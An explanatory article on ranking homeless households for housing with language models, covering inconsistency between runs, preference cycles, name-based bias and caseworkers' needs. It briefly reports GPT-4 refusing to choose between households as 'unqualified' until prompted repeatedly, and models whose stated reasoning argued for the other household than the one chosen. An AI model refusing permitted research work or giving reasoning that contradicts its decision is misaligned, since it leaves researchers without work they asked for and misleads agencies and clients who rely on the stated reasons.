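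When the models were given only risk ratings of low, medium or high, seven of the eight leaned towards outcomes. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception, with an average score of 6. An agency that replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with one of the others could therefore reverse its housing policy without anyone deciding to.

When the models saw only facts such as income and disability, each one usually repeated its choice for a given pair but favoured the lower-risk household in some pairs and the higher-risk one in others. The public's choices had been similarly mixed. These results are hard to interpret because the models hadn't seen the risk ratings that determined which household counted as higher-risk. A model could have always chosen the household it rated as riskier, but rated the risks differently. GPT-4 at first refused to choose, on the grounds that it was unqualified, but answered after repeated prompting.

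### Ranking real applicants

The second experiment used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To protect their privacy, the researchers ran two small models on their own computers, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a DeepSeek chat model (7 billion). DeepSeek's answers were so wordy that the researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract its choices. Gemini is a cloud service, so this step appears to conflict with their statement that they never sent data to the cloud.

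Language models are unreliable at sorting a long list at once, so the researchers had the model compare two households at a time. They covered about 40% of all possible pairs, which meant roughly 21,000 comparisons for the single adults alone. Rank Centrality then turned the answers into a ranking. It works like a walk from household to household, in which each step goes to one that the model preferred to the current one. The households where the walk spends the most time rank highest.

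The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model and compared the lists using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for reversed ones.

| Group | Llama, run 1 and run 2 | DeepSeek, run 1 and run 2 | Llama and VI-SPDAT (each run) | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT (each run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | -0.18, -0.19 | 0.12, 0.07 |
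| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | -0.07, -0.20 | 0.22, 0.17 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | -0.15, -0.16 | 0.06, 0.04 |

DeepSeek's second list for young people was almost unrelated to its first. Llama tended to rank people with high VI-SPDAT scores lower, while DeepSeek ranked them slightly higher. Neither model's rankings matched the city's other score, a measure of medical frailty, very closely.

The VI-SPDAT is a weak predictor, so disagreement with it isn't strong evidence against a language model. Part of the disagreement may also come from the prompt, which asked whom to prioritise for transitional housing without saying on what grounds. The researchers then treated the household the model chose as the more vulnerable one. A model that favoured people likely to succeed would produce negative correlations like Llama's.

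The disagreement between runs is harder to justify. The answers that most influenced the rankings changed from one run to the next, and some had opposite effects in different runs. Unanswered questions also influenced the rankings of families and young people. In Toronto, staff often left questions blank because the shelter was busy or the client was tired, so a household's rank could depend on how its interview went.

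The rankings also did little to predict who got rapid rehousing, transitional housing or permanent supportive housing. For single adults, the AUC was 0.69 for the VI-SPDAT, 0.62 for Llama and about 0.52 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every ranking was close to chance. The VI-SPDAT had an unfair advantage because caseworkers were supposed to use it. Its lead over Llama is also uncertain, since only 68 of the single adults got one of these services. A better test would be whether the households that the models ranked highest were the ones that later became homeless again, but neither this study nor its sequel examined that.

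### Three households in a circle

Even within a single run, a model's comparisons can be inconsistent. Suppose it compares a man with heart disease who sleeps in his car (A), a mother with two small children on a cousin's sofa (B) and a 19-year-old who has just left foster care (C). It rates A as more vulnerable than B because of his health, B as more vulnerable than C because of her children, and C as more vulnerable than A because of the teenager's age. Each answer is reasonable, but no waiting list can match all three, because whoever is first on the list, the model has rated someone else as more vulnerable.

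Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted these cycles in the same St. Louis assessments and in emergency-department records. They used Llama 3 again, along with small models from the DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their measure, the coefficient of consistency, is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. It can be converted into the share of all groups of three households that form a cycle, which would be 25% if the models answered by coin flip.

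| | Llama 3 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families: groups of three that form a cycle | 3.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Families: pairs in the same order in both runs | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Young people: groups of three that form a cycle | 2.1% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Young people: pairs in the same order in both runs | 96% | 94% | 96% |

Thirty households make 4,060 groups of three, so a 5% contradiction rate means about 200 contradictions. The ranking method has to resolve each one, and the result can depend on which pairs the software happened to ask about. In the example, if it never compares C with A, the list is A, B, C. If it skips A and B, the list is B, C, A, and if it skips B and C, the list is C, A, B, so any of the three households can come first. When the software asks about 40% of pairs, it makes all three comparisons in a group only 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), so staff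 would rarely see the contradiction.

In the St. Louis data, the rate of cycles stayed about the same at every list size. If a model went wrong only on close calls, cycles would become rarer as the list grew, because most pairs on a long list are far apart.

A model can produce cycles without answering at random. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's answers combine several rankings, each of them consistent. For example, one ranking might put health first (A, B, C), another children (B, C, A) and a third youth (C, A, B). A majority vote among them puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is the same cycle. On this view, the problem is that the agency hasn't told the model which concern matters most.

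### Steadier lists, and what they rank

The two runs agreed far more in 2026 than in 2025. Newer models alone can't explain the change, because both studies included Llama 3 and used the same households. The 2026 prompt defined vulnerability and asked for a short reason, and the researchers had revised it several times to get consistent answers. They also used a setting that makes a model's answers vary less. Because they made these changes together, it is unclear which helped most, but an agency that wrote its own prompt quickly might get results closer to those from 2025.

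A model can produce a repeatable list from contradictory answers. Qwen's lists were the most stable overall, but its answers contained the most cycles, while Llama had the fewest cycles and less stable lists. Pokharel and colleagues therefore recommend checking both. An agency would start with 30 households and ask about all 435 pairs. More comparisons won't fix a large number of cycles, but if there are few cycles and the lists still differ between runs, the agency should compare more pairs. Because both measures cover the whole list, an agency with 20 homes would also need to know how much the top 20 changes.

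Neither check shows whether the list is right. The 2026 prompt defined a household as more vulnerable if it was more likely to need homeless services again within two years *after getting help*. This definition favours people whom the help would not keep housed over those who would benefit most. It could also give a low rank to someone who is likely to die outside but would do well in a home.

Sometimes a model named one household in its decision but argued for the other in its reasoning, and the researchers used a second language model to work out the final choice. Such contradictions are a serious problem for a public agency, which has to document its reasons and hear appeals, because the explanation given to a client who lost out might support her claim.

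### Newer models

The models that ranked the St. Louis households were small ones from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with the strongest models of 2026. Privacy is one obstacle because most of those models run on their makers' servers, but an agency with better hardware could run a larger open model itself.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that newer models don't always contradict themselves less. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of written answers and measured how often their preferences formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five newer models which of two wrongs was worse. GPT-5.2's choices fitted a single ranking in 10 of 12 sets of questions, and the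 five models' choices did so in 36 of 60. In 26 of 30 comparisons, presenting the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking or whether there was one. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have made the choices more consistent.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is the closest test to housing. It gave 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 600 invented requests for help with rent, medical costs or education. The requests differed across groups only in names that suggested the person's race and gender. When models rated requests one at a time, Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored slightly higher than white ones. When models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came slightly lower than white ones and Black claimants did about as well. These gaps were tiny, but an audit that used only one format would have missed the change.

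The reason for the person's hardship mattered far more. When models divided $10,000 between claimants, people whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, got $469 more on average than people who had caused it themselves, for example by quitting a job. People with a stigmatised cause, such as heavy drinking, got a further $691 less, though those who said they were in recovery did better. The VI-SPDAT, by contrast, gives people a point towards priority if drinking has led them to lose their housing. Lukk didn't tell the models to put vulnerable people first. An agency might reduce this effect by doing so, but it would have to test that.

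### What caseworkers would hand over

Caseworkers have mostly asked for help reading case notes. Nelson, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Designing LLM-Based Support for Homelessness Caseworkers*, interviewed staff at a non-profit where a caseworker may see up to 60 walk-in clients a day. Some clients have years of notes, and staff have time to read no more than the latest five. Almost all of them thought a summary would help, for example by stopping them from referring someone to a treatment programme that had already failed for them.

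Caseworkers worried that a summary might leave out something important or prejudice them against a client. They also disagreed about what it should contain. One wanted as much history as possible so that clients wouldn't have to retell their trauma, while another preferred to focus on how the client was doing that day. Caseworkers who disagree about what belongs in a summary are unlikely to agree on a ranking based on one.

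*Automate, Assist, Avoid* (2026), a study of caseworkers at a Finnish public institution, also breaks decisions into parts to examine which sub-tasks a language model could usefully support. Agencies so far seem to use these models mainly to look up rules. In Los Angeles, a chatbot that explains benefit programmes improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, though staff tended to use it less over time. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail* describes a similar tool for benefit claims and how such projects can continue even when the tools underperform.

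No agency appears to have announced that it uses a language model to rank households for housing in 2026. Unofficial use would be harder to detect, because a caseworker can ask a chatbot to compare two clients without anyone's permission. Malmö University's *Formal and informal use of large language models in social assistance* describes a Swedish research project, running from July 2026 to 2030, on this kind of use by social workers.

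### Are people any more consistent?

People are inconsistent too. The same person's VI-SPDAT score could change with the interviewer, and Wasson and colleagues note that changing the order of the options can reverse people's moral choices. St. Louis caseworkers' decisions were regular enough for a model to predict most of them, but this doesn't show how often their judgements would form cycles. There seems to be no human figure to compare with the language models' 2% to 5%. A caseworker who spent a minute on each of the 435 pairs could provide one in just over seven hours.

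Even if caseworkers did worse than a language model, different caseworkers would make different errors, so a client misjudged by one might do better with another. A single language model used across a city could apply the same bias to everyone.

Agencies that already use a questionnaire or a risk score should also compare a language model with that. Both tools give each household one number, so they can't produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. A risk score also gives the same list every time if the records and settings are unchanged. An agency could instead have a language model give each household a numerical rating, one household at a time. This would remove the cycles, but the ratings could still vary between runs, and Lukk's results suggest that different groups might gain than in a ranking.
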